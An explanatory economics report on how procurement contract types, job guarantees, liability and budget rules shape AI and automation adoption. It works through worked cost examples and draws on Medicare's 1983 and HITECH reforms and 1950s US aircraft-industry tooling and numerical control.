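# How contracts, union agreements, liability and budgets affect AI adoption in the public sector

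## How public bodies pay for work, and why that affects automation

Governments, and the industries they pay or closely regulate, often adopt automation at a different pace from ordinary private firms, even when they can all buy the same machines. Automation means having a machine or program do a task that people did before, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one kind of automation. Four things help explain the difference in pace: the type of contract a public body uses to pay for work, the agreements that it or its suppliers have with their workers, the law on who pays when something goes wrong, and the rules on how the public body may spend its budget. Any of the four can slow automation down or speed it up.

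Adoption measures whether an agency has acquired a system, and use measures how much of the work the system then does. A ministry can adopt an AI tool widely but hardly use it, for example if it buys a licence for every official and only one in ten has opened the program a year later.

### From budget to renewal

A public purchase begins when a legislature grants an appropriation, which is permission for an agency to spend money on a stated purpose within a stated period. Officials then write down what the agency needs, choose a type of contract and invite suppliers to compete. The winner does the work for an agreed term, often several years. When the term ends, the agency buys again, either from the same supplier on new terms or through a new competition.

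A private firm can skip or reorder most of the steps a public body follows to pay for work. Its managers can move money between purposes mid-year, call a supplier they trust, settle design and price together, and extend a successful contract without inviting other bids. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) compared how the two sectors bought buildings in Northern California in the late 1990s. Private owners of non-residential buildings negotiated with a builder in 44% of projects and used open competitive bidding in 18%, while public bodies used competitive bidding in 97%.

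Public procurement law favours auctions for good reasons, chiefly to ensure equal opportunity and prevent corruption. But buyers and suppliers barely talk in an auction, and in a sealed-bid auction the buyer mainly learns each supplier's price. A supplier that knows software could do two-fifths of the work has little chance to say so before the agency writes its specification, which may state how many staff the supplier must provide. *Public procurement design* (Tadelis, 2012) argues more generally that procurement rules restrict both the contracts public bodies can sign and how they can award them, while private firms face no such restrictions and, studies suggest, get better value as a result.

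In the United States, Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, sets the rules on contract types. It makes fixed-price contracts the default, a preference that a presidential order strengthened in April 2026, and requires officials to explain in writing why they chose any other type. It also bars contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs for commercial products and services, which include most off-the-shelf software.

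### Who keeps a labour saving

Suppose a company processes benefit claims for a public agency and spends $15m a year on labour. An AI tool costing $1m a year would cut that labour bill by 40%, or $6m, so the company's yearly cost would fall to $10m. Whether the company has any reason to buy the tool depends on how the agency pays.

Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs, so the supplier keeps any saving and bears any overrun. Suppose the agency pays $16.05m a year, which is the expected cost of $15m plus 7%. The company makes $1.05m a year without the tool and $6.05m with it, because the tool cuts its costs to $10m.

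Under a cost-plus contract, also called a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer repays the supplier's allowable costs and adds a fee. *Part 16* forbids a fee that is a percentage of actual cost, because that would let a supplier earn more by spending more. In the common cost-plus-fixed-fee form, the two sides agree the fee before the work starts, and it stays the same whatever the work costs. If they agree on 7% of the estimated $15m, the fee is $1.05m. Once the company installs the tool, the agency's bill drops from $16.05m to $11.05m and the company still earns $1.05m. At renewal, officials negotiate the cost and the fee afresh. A 7% fee on $10m is $0.70m, so installing the tool and reorganising its workforce has cut the company's fee by a third.

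Some public bodies use time-and-materials contracts, under which they pay a set rate for each hour worked, plus materials. If the rate covers wages and a 10% margin, the company bills $16.5m for its $15m of labour and makes $1.5m. With the tool, it has only $9m of labour to bill for, so its profit falls to $0.9m, assuming the agency reimburses the $1m tool at cost, as a material. If the contract has no line for software, the company pays for the tool itself and loses $0.1m a year, even though the job now costs far less to do.

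A shared-savings contract falls between the two extremes, with the supplier and buyer splitting any saving against an agreed target. US federal buyers call these incentive contracts. The parties agree on a target cost, a target profit and a formula for adjusting the profit when the actual cost is above or below target. If the target cost is $15m and the split is even, the tool's $5m saving adds $2.5m to the company's target profit of $1.05m.

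| Contract | Supplier's yearly profit without the tool | Supplier's yearly profit with the tool | Agency pays without the tool | Agency pays with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $1.05m | $6.05m | $16.05m | $16.05m |
| Shared savings, split evenly | $1.05m | $3.55m | $16.05m | $13.55m |
| Cost-plus, fixed fee | $1.05m | $1.05m | $16.05m | $11.05m |
| Time and materials, tool billed at cost | $1.50m | $0.90m | $16.50m | $10.90m |
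| Time and materials, tool not billed | $1.50m | −$0.10m | $16.50m | $9.90m |

The supplier has the least reason to install the tool under the contracts that would save the agency the most, so the agency may never get the savings shown in the lower rows.

Some contracts require a set amount of labour, even when the price is fixed. *Part 16* allows a "firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort" contract, mostly for research and studies, in which the government pays a fixed sum for a fixed amount of work time. A supplier that used a program to finish in half the hours would not have met its obligation. One type of cost-plus contract also requires the supplier to provide a stated level of effort for a stated period, and the agency pays the fee if it finds the performance satisfactory.

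Suppliers also have reasons to automate that are not in the table. A supplier with lower costs can bid lower in the next competition, and suppliers can move staff freed by a tool to other paid contracts. These reasons are weaker where a supplier faces few rivals or has no other work for those staff.

### Why the length of the contract matters

The $6.05m profit under a fixed price lasts only until the price is reset. If the agency finds at renewal that the company's costs are now $10m and offers that plus 7%, the new price is $10.70m and the profit is $0.70m. That is the same profit as in the cost-plus case and less than the company earned before it bought the tool.

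The agency has several ways of finding out. US defence officials, for example, may ask contractors for pricing data to check that a price is "fair and reasonable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contract Pricing*. *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy* (Rogerson, 1992) explains that when the Department of Defense buys a specialised item that only one firm makes, it has no competing bids to go by and sets the price from the expected cost of production. Where there are competing bids, they give the agency this information, because rivals that can buy the same AI tool will bid close to $10.70m. Under one type of contract in *Part 16*, the parties agree a firm price for an opening period and then reopen it at stated dates, which may be as little as twelve months apart.

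Most automation needs money up front, for connecting systems, cleaning data and retraining staff. If the tool in the example has a one-off cost of $8m, whether the company gains from it depends on how long its fixed-price contract has left to run. With one year left, the company would save $5m and spend $8m, so it waits. With two years left, it comes out $2m ahead, but then earns $0.35m a year less than before under the renewed contract, which reduces that gain by $1.75m over a five-year term. With five years left, it gains $17m before any renewal.

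Economists call this the ratchet effect, a term from the study of central planning, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey of the work that won him that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes his analysis of the effect with Jean-Jacques Laffont. A supplier has no reason to cut costs if it expects any reduction to bring a tighter price soon afterwards. One remedy is for the buyer to commit to infrequent reviews, and so deliberately remain ignorant of what the work costs. The supplier has to believe this commitment, but an official who promises in year one not to look at its books may have left by year three, and the successor will be under pressure to explain why the public is paying $16.05m for $10m of work.

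That pressure has some justification. During a five-year fixed price the taxpayer gets nothing from the tool, and from the sixth year the bill is $5.35m a year lower. Under cost-plus, the saving may never arrive. Rogerson viewed defence profits in a similar way, arguing that part of the profit exists to give firms a reason to innovate, though the Pentagon's profit rules at the time did not acknowledge this.

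### The case for and against a fixed price

Laffont and Tirole's basic model, from 1986, puts fixed-price, cost-plus and everything between them into one formula. The supplier announces an expected cost, does the work, and the buyer then observes the actual cost. The payment is

payment = *a* + *b* × (actual cost − announced cost)

where *a* is a lump sum and *b* is the share of any overrun that the buyer pays. If *b* is 1 the contract is cost-plus, and if *b* is 0 it is a fixed price. Put in the example's figures, with *a* at $16.05m, an announced cost of $15m and an actual cost of $10m, and the payment comes to $11.05m when *b* is 1, $16.05m when *b* is 0 and $13.55m when *b* is one half, as in the table. In the model a manager with *b* at 1 makes no effort to cut costs.

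Laffont and Tirole argue that *b* should not always be 0, because the supplier knows its own costs better than the buyer does. To be sure that an inefficient supplier will accept a fixed price, the buyer has to set the price high, and an efficient supplier then keeps the difference as profit. Public money is expensive to raise, because taxes distort the economy, so the buyer should tolerate some waste to avoid overpaying. In the model, the buyer does best by offering a menu of contracts. The most efficient firm chooses a fixed price, and less efficient firms choose contracts in which the buyer bears part of the overrun. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that, under some convenient assumptions, a simpler menu of one fixed-price and one cost-reimbursement contract achieves at least three-quarters of the gain. It also cites a study of French public transport, by Philippe Gagnepain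 and Marc Ivaldi, in which cost-plus contracts left society worse off because operators did too little to cut costs.

In the same model, efficient firms prefer fixed-price contracts. So if a study of real contracts finds lower costs or more machines among fixed-price suppliers, part of the reason may be that better-run companies chose those contracts.

Paying suppliers for their costs does not always discourage automation. Under rate-of-return regulation, an old way of controlling utilities, the regulator lets a firm charge enough to earn up to a set return on its capital. In 1962 Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that such a firm has a reason to buy too much capital relative to its other inputs. The cost-plus supplier in the example also bears none of the tool's $1m cost. If the buyer reimburses equipment without question and pays a profit on top, the supplier will probably buy a lot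 of it, whether or not it saves labour.

The best-known objection to fixed prices is that quality can suffer. A contract for claims processing can state how many claims the company must decide each month, but it is much harder to specify how carefully staff should read an unusual letter or how patiently they should speak to a confused caller. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models such gaps, with prisons as its main example. In the model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which usually lowers quality somewhat, or into raising quality, and the contract covers neither. Whoever controls the facility decides on changes that the contract does not mention, so a private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the whole saving. Its incentive to cut costs is typically too strong because the loss of quality falls on other people.

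A public employee with the same idea needs the government's approval to carry it out, and the government can replace the employee and still get part of the saving. If the idea saves $5m without harming quality, and the agency could get half of that without the manager who thought of it, only the other $2.5m is open to bargaining. In the model, the two sides split that evenly, so the manager gets $1.25m, while a contractor would keep the full $5m. A civil servant on a fixed pay scale would get nothing. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is generally cheaper, but that its quality may be higher or lower than the government's own. The more a cost cut damages quality that a contract cannot specify, the stronger the case for keeping the work in-house.

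Customer choice can partly enforce quality where a contract cannot. In Laffont and Tirole's analysis, when customers can judge quality before they buy, a regulator can hold a firm to a strict price and still protect quality by tying its pay to sales, because poor quality drives customers away. People claiming benefits cannot take their claim to another office, so their agency has no such signal of quality.

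The other main objection is about change. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, started from private building contracts, where plans often fail on site and the two parties have to agree on new work. Under a cost-plus contract the buyer simply pays for the change. Under a fixed price the builder is entitled to refuse extra work until the parties settle a new sum, and they argue over it. A buyer can avoid arguments by paying for fuller plans, but the more complex the project, the more those plans cost. For a given set of plans their reasoning comes down to a comparison. A fixed price is the better choice when

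*S* > *p* × *F*

where *S* is the cost that the supplier saves because it has a fixed price, *p* is the chance that something comes up that the plans do not cover, and *F* is the extra loss from renegotiating a fixed price. In the claims example *S* is $5m. If a major change in the benefit rules would cost the agency $12m in disputes and delay, a fixed price is worth having when the chance of such a change is 20%, for an expected loss of $2.4m. At 60% the expected loss is $7.2m and cost-plus is better.

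The building data fit this. Bajari and colleagues found that private owners were more likely to negotiate contracts for more complex projects, and negotiated contracts are usually cost-plus. Even fairly plain work has a large *p* × *F*. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis) estimates that the costs of adapting highway paving contracts after award came to about 10% of the winning bid. On much more complex work, Boeing has said it will no longer bid for fixed-price contracts to develop new weapons, after losses on its KC-46 tanker and T-7A trainer aircraft (Miller and Clift, 2025, *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design*). In *The Fix Is In*, the law firm Jenner & Block expects that officials who use fixed prices for ill-defined needs will have to modify the contracts repeatedly, and that some suppliers will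 cut corners. The evidence is thinner for very large projects, where Makovšek and Bridge, in *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, consider the effects of strong cost incentives still unclear.

A long fixed-price contract suits AI work that an agency can describe in advance and check afterwards, such as reading standard forms. Building a new system around models that improve every few months is much harder to describe and check in this way, so a fixed price for it will either deter suppliers or lead to legal disputes.

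### Labour agreements, liability and budgets

Even a supplier that would keep all the savings from automation may not be able to achieve them. Many public employees, and many workers at firms that depend on public contracts, have a job guarantee, a promise in a labour agreement or law that the employer will not lay off current employees because of new technology. The employer can then shrink its workforce only by not replacing people who leave or retire. If 8% of the original claims staff leave each year, the company needs five years to reach the 40% reduction, and by the end of the first year it is saving only $1.2m a year in labour with a tool that costs $1m. Labour agreements can also make automation easier, because workers who know their jobs are safe, or who receive part of the saving, have less reason to resist it.

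The effect of liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, depends on whether anyone can tell in advance who will have to pay. When a program contributes to a mistake, those who might have to pay include the person who relied on it, that person's employer and the company that sold it. In medicine, courts decide whether a doctor was negligent by asking what a competent professional would have done, a test known as the standard of care. A doctor who follows an unfamiliar program against normal practice therefore takes a legal risk that a colleague who ignores it does not. Once most competent doctors consult the program, ignoring it may become the legal risk. Doctors may therefore leave a tool unused for years after their hospital buys it, then adopt it quickly.

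Budget rules matter most when a public body does the work itself. Many governments budget separately for capital costs (spending on lasting assets) and running costs (wages and services). If the agency employed the claims staff directly, it might need $8m of capital to save $5m a year in running costs. A private firm could borrow the $8m and repay it in under two years, but an agency with no capital money left cannot, however large its wage bill. Even if the agency finds the money, it may not benefit, because the legislature may cut its next appropriation by $5m, just as a supplier may have its price cut when its costs fall. However, an agency can be tempted to buy sooner than it otherwise would if its money lapses at the end of the year.

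The fastest adopter is not necessarily the best run. The main model in *The Proper Scope of Government* assumes that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, though the paper acknowledges that it can in practice, as when prison guards are not trained. Suppose the claims tool wrongly refuses 1% of 500,000 claims a year, and each mistake costs the claimant and the agency a combined $1,500 to put right. The mistakes would cost $7.5m a year, while the tool would save $5m. A company paid a fixed price would still install it at once if its contract had no accuracy requirement. A company on a cost-plus contract would have no reason to install it, and the public would be better off.

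## US hospitals: the Medicare payment reforms of 1983 and 2009

Medicare is the US federal government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, and for some younger people with disabilities or kidney failure. It pays for care in hospitals that mostly belong to charities, companies or local governments. Acemoglu and Finkelstein found in *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries* (2008) that Medicare patients took up 38% of patient days in the average hospital in 1983. That share is large enough for Medicare's payment rules to influence which machines a hospital buys and how many nurses it employs. Congress rewrote those rules in 1983 to control spending, and in 2009 it used Medicare to pay hospitals for installing electronic records.

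### From repaid costs to a fixed payment

Before October 1983, Medicare paid hospitals much as a buyer pays under a cost-plus contract. Each hospital reported its inpatient costs, and Medicare repaid a share of the wages, supplies, equipment and buildings based on the proportion of patient days used by Medicare patients. Into the early 1980s, Medicare also paid a guaranteed profit on some or all of those costs, according to The Incidental Economist, a health economics blog, so a hospital could earn more by spending more. Hospital spending had grown faster than the economy for decades, and Congress wanted to slow that growth.

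Under the new rules, Medicare put each patient into one of 468 diagnosis groups and paid the hospital a fixed sum for that group, however much the hospital spent. *Hospital Reimbursement under Medicare* lists a few exceptions, including some unusually expensive patients and the direct costs of medical education. The most important exception for machines was capital. Medicare kept repaying its share of interest and depreciation (the yearly cost of equipment and buildings as they wear out), largely because officials found it harder to design a fixed payment for these.

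The reform therefore raised the price of labour to a hospital and left the price of machines unchanged. Suppose Medicare's share of a hospital's costs is 38% and it repays that share in full. Before the reform, the hospital bore 62 cents of each extra dollar it spent on nurses or machines. Afterwards it bore the whole dollar for nurses and 62 cents for machines. Suppose also that a machine costs $100,000 a year and saves $80,000 of nursing time. Under the old rules, the machine cost the hospital $62,000 and saved it $49,600, a loss of $12,400. Under the new rules, it still cost the hospital $62,000 but saved it $80,000, a gain of $18,000. The machine costs more than the labour it replaces, and the hospital gains only because Medicare contributes $38,000.

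The hospital could also expect to keep that gain. Medicare based the fixed sum on past costs and on regional and national averages. A single hospital could do little to lower these by cutting its own costs now, so it was protected from the ratchet effect.

Dearer labour does not guarantee more machines, though. A hospital under pressure may simply shrink, and a smaller hospital needs fewer scanners as well as fewer nurses. Acemoglu and Finkelstein's model gives the condition for hospitals to buy more capital when the fixed payment is too low to make up for the dearer labour:

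σ > 1 / (1 − α)

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when the hospital uses 1% more of both labour and capital. σ measures how easily labour and capital can replace each other, as the percentage by which capital per worker rises when the relative price of labour rises by 1%. If α is 0.5, the hospital increases its capital only if σ is above 2. If α is 1, it cuts its capital along with its labour, whatever the value of σ. Theory alone therefore could not show how the reform would affect technology.

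### What hospitals did after 1983

The new rules reached most hospitals within a year, so a plain before-and-after comparison would mix their effect with everything else that changed in the mid-1980s. Earlier studies that made this comparison found little conclusive evidence about technology. Acemoglu and Finkelstein compared hospitals with one another instead. On the arithmetic above, the reform made labour two and a half times as expensive relative to machines in hospitals where Medicare patients took up 60% of patient days, but only 11% more expensive where they took up 10%. If the reform changed what hospitals bought, purchases at the two kinds of hospital should have diverged from 1984 and not before.

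The data came from the American Hospital Association's yearly census for 1980 to 1986, with about 6,200 hospitals a year and 43,188 observations in all. Acemoglu and Finkelstein left out four states that had their own payment systems. They gave a Medicare share of zero to the roughly 15% of hospitals that the reform exempted, such as psychiatric, children's and federal hospitals. In its simplest form the comparison is

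outcome = hospital effect + year effect + β × (Medicare share in 1983, counted only from 1984 on)

The hospital effect removes lasting differences between hospitals, the year effect removes changes common to all of them in a given year, and β measures the extra change at hospitals with more Medicare patients.

The study measured the ratio of capital to labour as depreciation's share of operating expenses, which averaged 4.5%. The estimate of β was 1.13 percentage points, which at the average Medicare share amounts to a rise of about 0.4 points, or roughly 10%, in the first three years. The ratio rose because hospitals spent less on labour; they did not raise their total capital spending relative to earlier trends. The estimates imply that by the third year the average hospital's operating expenses, most of them payroll, were about 7% lower than they would have been without the reform.

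Hospitals also acquired more kinds of equipment and services. The census covered 113 kinds over the period, and the average hospital had 25. The reform added about one per hospital in three years, or 4%. This count is crude because it gives a chaplaincy the same weight as a CT scanner, so Acemoglu and Finkelstein also looked separately at ten advanced technologies. The reform sped up the adoption of six or seven of them, depending on the statistical model. After a correction for testing ten technologies at once, the effect remained statistically significant for three: open-heart surgery, CT scanners and neonatal intensive care. Of the hospitals without a CT scanner in 1980, 41% had one by 1986, and the reform accounts for about nine percentage points of that.

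Few of these machines do a nurse's work, so they probably affected labour by shortening hospital stays. A hospital that diagnoses and treats a patient intensively at the start can send the patient home sooner, and each day in bed takes a lot of nursing. Stays shortened more at hospitals with more Medicare patients. But a fixed payment rewards early discharge even without new equipment, so the shorter stays do not prove that equipment replaced nurses. The adoption of neonatal intensive care is also hard to explain, because Medicare has almost no newborn patients. Acemoglu and Finkelstein suggest that managers may have turned to patients who had become relatively more profitable, or that hospitals had enough freedom in their accounts to charge some unrelated equipment to Medicare.

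The check for earlier trends supports the finding on the capital-labour ratio. Hospitals with many Medicare patients looked no different from the others in 1983, compared with the three years before, and the gap opened in 1984. The evidence on the number of technologies is less clear, because those same hospitals fell behind in 1981 and had not caught up when the reform began. The average hospital gained one technology when measured against all four earlier years, but only about a quarter of one by 1986 when measured against 1980 alone, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate held up, and in one case grew, when Acemoglu and Finkelstein allowed in several ways for a recovery from the earlier drop.

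Much of the capital-labour result comes from comparing ordinary hospitals with exempt ones. Among the hospitals the reform covered, the yearly effect is only about a third as large, so I trust the direction of the change more than the 10% figure.

 The effect was much the same in public, charitable and for-profit hospitals, except that the rise in technology was larger in public ones.

The census recorded whether a hospital had a given technology, but not how often staff used it, whether the hospital had replaced an old version with a better one, or whether patients benefited. Earlier research on the reform had found no substantial harm to patients' health, but that does not show that the extra equipment helped them. A similar reform might affect a utility quite differently, because capital accounted for about 13% of value added in health services at the time, compared with 64% in electricity,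 gas and sanitary services.

### When Medicare fixed the payment for capital too

Many health economists had expected the reform to slow the spread of expensive technology, because they assumed a hospital would have to pay for a new scanner out of the same fixed payment it would have received without one. Their reasoning was sound for a payment that covered all costs, but they overlooked the exception for capital.

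Congress had meant the exception to be temporary. The 1983 law guaranteed it for three years, and repeated last-minute delays extended it to October 1991, when Medicare began a ten-year move to fixed payments for capital. Since 2001 hospitals have borne the full cost of an extra machine for Medicare patients, as they do for an extra nurse. IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a hospital association's summary of the rules, lists base rates per patient of $6,848.98 for operating costs and $540.03 for capital for the year that began in October 2026, before adjustments such as those for diagnosis and local wages.

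The table applies all three sets of rules to the earlier example and to another machine that also costs $100,000 a year but saves $120,000 of labour.

| Medicare's rules | Hospital's yearly gain from a machine that saves $80,000 of labour | Hospital's yearly gain from a machine that saves $120,000 of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Repays labour and capital (before October 1983) | −$12,400 | $12,400 |
| Fixed payment for labour, repays capital (1983 to 1991) | $18,000 | $58,000 |
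| Fixed payment for both (since 2001) | −$20,000 | $20,000 |

When both payments are fixed, the hospital buys the machine that saves more than it costs and rejects the other. It also has less reason to buy equipment that improves care without saving money. This is why Medicare pays extra for some new technologies and why payment codes matter to companies selling diagnostic AI. Acemoglu and Finkelstein found that the shift towards capital and technology lasted until 1990, but they did not study the years after Medicare began to fix the payment for capital, so the last row is a prediction.

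### Paying hospitals to install electronic records

Fixed payments did not bring electronic patient records into most hospitals. In 2008 only 9.4% of non-federal hospitals had even a basic system, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. One explanation is that a hospital pays for the system while much of the benefit goes to others, such as insurers, who pay less when care becomes more efficient. Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014) discuss this explanation in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, along with the possibility that hospitals doubted the systems were worth the price and were waiting for better ones.

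Congress acted on the first view in February 2009 by passing the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act. The Act provided up to $27bn for hospitals and clinicians who installed a certified system and showed "meaningful use" of it by meeting targets for tasks such as entering prescriptions electronically. For a hospital with 10,000 discharges a year, the payment formula started with $1.77m plus $200 per discharge, or $3.77m, which Medicare multiplied by its share of the hospital's patients. At 38%, the hospital received $1.43m in the first year and smaller sums in the next three, for a total of $3.58m. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, offered a similar payment. The typical hospital without an advanced system could expect $5.3m from both programmes, against a cost of at least $10m.

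In October 2014, Medicare began withholding part of the yearly increase in its rates from hospitals that missed the targets. It withheld a quarter of the increase at first, then half, then three-quarters. By 2018 more than 96% of eligible hospitals met the targets, according to the *2019 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment Fact Sheet* (2018) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. The penalty still applies, and IHA calculates that it turns a 2.3% rise into a 0.1% cut for the current year. Medicare still pays small rural "critical access" hospitals on a cost basis. They receive 101% of their reasonable costs if they comply and 100% if they do not, according to CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Guide for Eligible Hospitals* (2026).

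Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha measured the effect of the HITECH payments in a 2017 article in *Health Affairs*. Only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible, so they compared 4,268 of these with 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015. After the payments began in 2011, the yearly rise in the share of hospitals with at least a basic electronic health record went from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1 to 3.3 points among ineligible ones. Adler-Milstein and Jha credited HITECH with the difference between these two increases, 7.9 points a year when calculated from unrounded figures. Adler-Milstein told Health Data Management, in *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, that the effect was especially strong in for-profit hospitals.

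This comparison assumes that without the money, adoption would have sped up equally in both groups. That is doubtful, because eligible hospitals were already adopting electronic records much faster before 2011, and a maturing market for hospital software may have helped them more. The measure of adoption was also generous. According to *Health Affairs* (2017), a Healthcare Innovation news report on the article, a hospital counted if ten functions, such as medication lists and doctors' notes, were working in a single clinical unit.

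Dranove and colleagues put the effect much lower. They studied only independent hospitals and tested whether those that stood to receive more money relative to their costs signed contracts for advanced systems sooner. The share with such a system rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. They estimate that without HITECH it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013, so the Act sped up adoption by about two years. Most of the money went to hospitals that would have had a system anyway. The average payment to a hospital with a system was $6.2m, and 10 of every 77 such hospitals had one because of the Act, so each additional adopter cost about $48m.

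That estimate may be too low. The method measures only the extra response of hospitals with more to gain. If the Act also prompted all hospitals to adopt electronic records, by signalling that these were now the norm, the calculation treats that effect as adoption that would have happened anyway. The data also end in 2011, the first year of payments. Both studies found that the money sped up adoption, but it remains unclear whether it did so by a couple of years or by much more.

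### Complaints about the records

Doctors and nurses complained that the new systems took time away from patients. The payment rules probably made this worse, because they rewarded hospitals for completing required steps, such as collecting specified data and counting secure messages. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* describes these requirements as disconnected from clinical workflows, and some critics called the scheme a "check the box" programme. A hospital could meet every target with a system that slowed its staff down, because payment did not depend on saving their time. Software companies had to pass a certification test before their products were installed, but later checks on how the products worked "were never effective", according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*.

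The other main complaint was that the systems did not exchange data. A patient's record could be electronic in one hospital and unavailable in the next, and a hospital that paid to connect them would often have helped a competitor. Healthcare Dive reported that Adler-Milstein and Jha themselves named data exchange and ease of use as unsolved problems. In April 2018 CMS renamed the scheme the Promoting Interoperability Program to shift its focus to data sharing. CMS's rules for 2026 require hospitals to report on their exchange of health information and declare that they have not knowingly restricted their system's ability to work with others.

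Hospitals that met the meaningful-use targets for electronic records did not spend less per patient or earn higher margins, according to research reviewed in *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds*. The evidence that electronic records make care safer is stronger, although most of the safety studies compared hospitals with full systems to hospitals with little or nothing.

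## Aircraft plants and defence contractors: cost-plus contracts from 1951 to 2026

Medicare stopped repaying most hospital labour costs in 1983, but the US military still repays many of its suppliers' costs. The practice spread during the world wars, when speed mattered more than price, and continued in the aircraft industry of the 1950s, whose main customer was the Air Force. The government also owned much of the industry's plant. In 1956 Boeing used 9.4 million square feet of government-owned space and 6.5 million of its own or leased space, according to *The Jet Makers*, a history of the American aerospace industry from 1945 to 1972.

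### The jigs that the industry turned down in 1951

In the 1940s most of an aircraft's skin was thin aluminium sheet, which bends easily. To join the pieces in the right shape, workers clamped them into a jig, a rigid frame that American firms welded to fit one part of one aircraft design. By the time North American Aviation had built 620 of its F-86 fighters, it had spent 2.22 million hours on tooling, or about 3,600 per aircraft, and 2.09 million on engineering.

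German firms had built their wartime jigs from standard cast parts that clamped together, which took 40% of the time American firms needed. Workers could also alter a jig when the design changed and reuse the parts when production ended. The parts were expensive and most worthwhile when firms used them widely, so the German government had ordered the whole industry to adopt them. If half of North American's tooling hours went into jigs, the German method would have saved about 670,000 hours on the F-86.

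The Air Force hired Republic Aviation to adapt the system, and the two presented it to an industry conference in 1951 along with a simpler optical method of aligning large tools. The industry accepted the optical method but rejected the jigs. Its objections were vague and mostly reflected satisfaction with welding. The Korean War was under way, and according to *The Jet Makers*, costs were "of little consequence to either the industry or the Air Force".

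Cost-based payment and the war each explain part of the refusal. If the Air Force repaid the welders' wages, a firm that cut welding hours by 60% would pass the saving to the Air Force and bear the disruption itself. But the industry also needed to raise output quickly, and even a firm with a fixed price might have put off retooling while it had a backlog of urgent orders. The years after the war are better evidence of the contracts' effect. Production runs became shorter, which suited the German system, and the French manufacturer Dassault adopted it, but nobody in the United States had proposed it again by the 1970s.

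### The machine tools that the Air Force paid for

Jets needed thicker skins than propeller aircraft, and firms had to mill them to shape. The wing skin of Boeing's B-47 bomber was five-eighths of an inch thick where it met the body and tapered to three-sixteenths at the tip. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, proposed steering the cutting tool by calculated coordinates and won an Air Force contract to develop the idea in 1949. He brought in engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the Air Force later contracted with MIT directly. Their work led to numerical control, in which coded instructions on a tape move the machine instead of a machinist turning its handles.

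*The Jet Makers* dates the MIT contract to 1952 and the first numerically controlled machine in regular use to 1956. These machines soon made 80% of all machined parts in the industry, and by one estimate they were four times as productive as ordinary ones. They suited aircraft work because it required complicated parts in small batches.

Few firms wanted the early numerically controlled machine tools, which were expensive and required programmers. According to the historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), the Air Force created a market by paying for more than a hundred of them and installing them in its contractors' plants. It also paid the contractors while they learned to use them.

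When the buyer repays a contractor's costs, the contractor gains little from a machine that saves labour and loses little on one that does not. What it installs then depends on its own habits and the buyer's wishes. The firms kept their existing methods when the Air Force only recommended the German jigs, but they took the numerically controlled machines when the Air Force bought them outright.

A buyer with this much influence can also choose badly. After the war the Air Force had giant presses built, modelled on 30,000-ton German machines, because it expected to stamp out large airframe sections for thousands of aircraft. The government cut the funds when it became clear that wartime volumes would not return. The presses it finished seem to have eventually paid for themselves, but they were never used on anything like the scale the Air Force had expected.

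### Did managers choose numerical control to weaken machinists?

Noble argued that military money also influenced which kind of automation the industry got. In the late 1940s General Electric and others had developed record-playback, a cheaper alternative to numerical control. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements and then repeated them, so the method still depended on the machinist's skill. Numerical control moved much of that skill to programmers in an office, where managers could supervise it more easily, at a time when American machinists had strong unions. In Noble's account, managers and Air Force engineers wanted this control over the work for its own sake, and the managers could afford it because the Air Force was paying.

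Engineers give a simpler explanation. A recording is only as accurate as the part the machinist made, and the industry had been unable to cut long, tapered, curved skins accurately by hand. Every design change would also have required a new master part. J. Francis Reintjes, who had directed the MIT laboratory that did much of the work, gives a similar account in *Numerical Control* (1991). The machines also did not always take control away from machinists, since in many smaller shops the operators wrote or corrected the programs themselves.

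The main question is whether the more expensive machine could do work that the cheaper one could not. It probably could for the aircraft parts that prompted the project, so the argument about control adds little there. Noble's case is stronger for the simpler work to which firms later applied the same technology. A shop making simple brackets did not need mathematically defined curves, and the recording machines might have survived in such shops if more of the early development money had come from customers who compared prices.

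### How profit based on cost weakens the motive to invest

*Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (Rogerson, 1994) describes incentive problems between the government and its defence suppliers, and others within the government. When only one firm can make a weapon, officials tend to allow more profit when they expect higher costs, so a cheaper method can reduce the supplier's profit on the next contract as well as the price.

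Fixed prices only delay this, because the Pentagon usually buys a weapon in successive lots and prices each one afresh. IDA (2013), a research institute that advises the Pentagon, explains that officials negotiate later contracts before they know the actual costs of earlier ones, so a contractor keeps any saving for a while. Suppose a firm builds 20 aircraft a year and could spend $30m of its own money on retooling to save $1m on each aircraft. If the price of the next lot reflects the saving, the firm recovers only $20m and doesn't retool. If the information takes another year to reach the negotiators, it recovers $40m and goes ahead. The delay has the same effect as a promise not to reset the price, but doesn't rely on officials to keep it.

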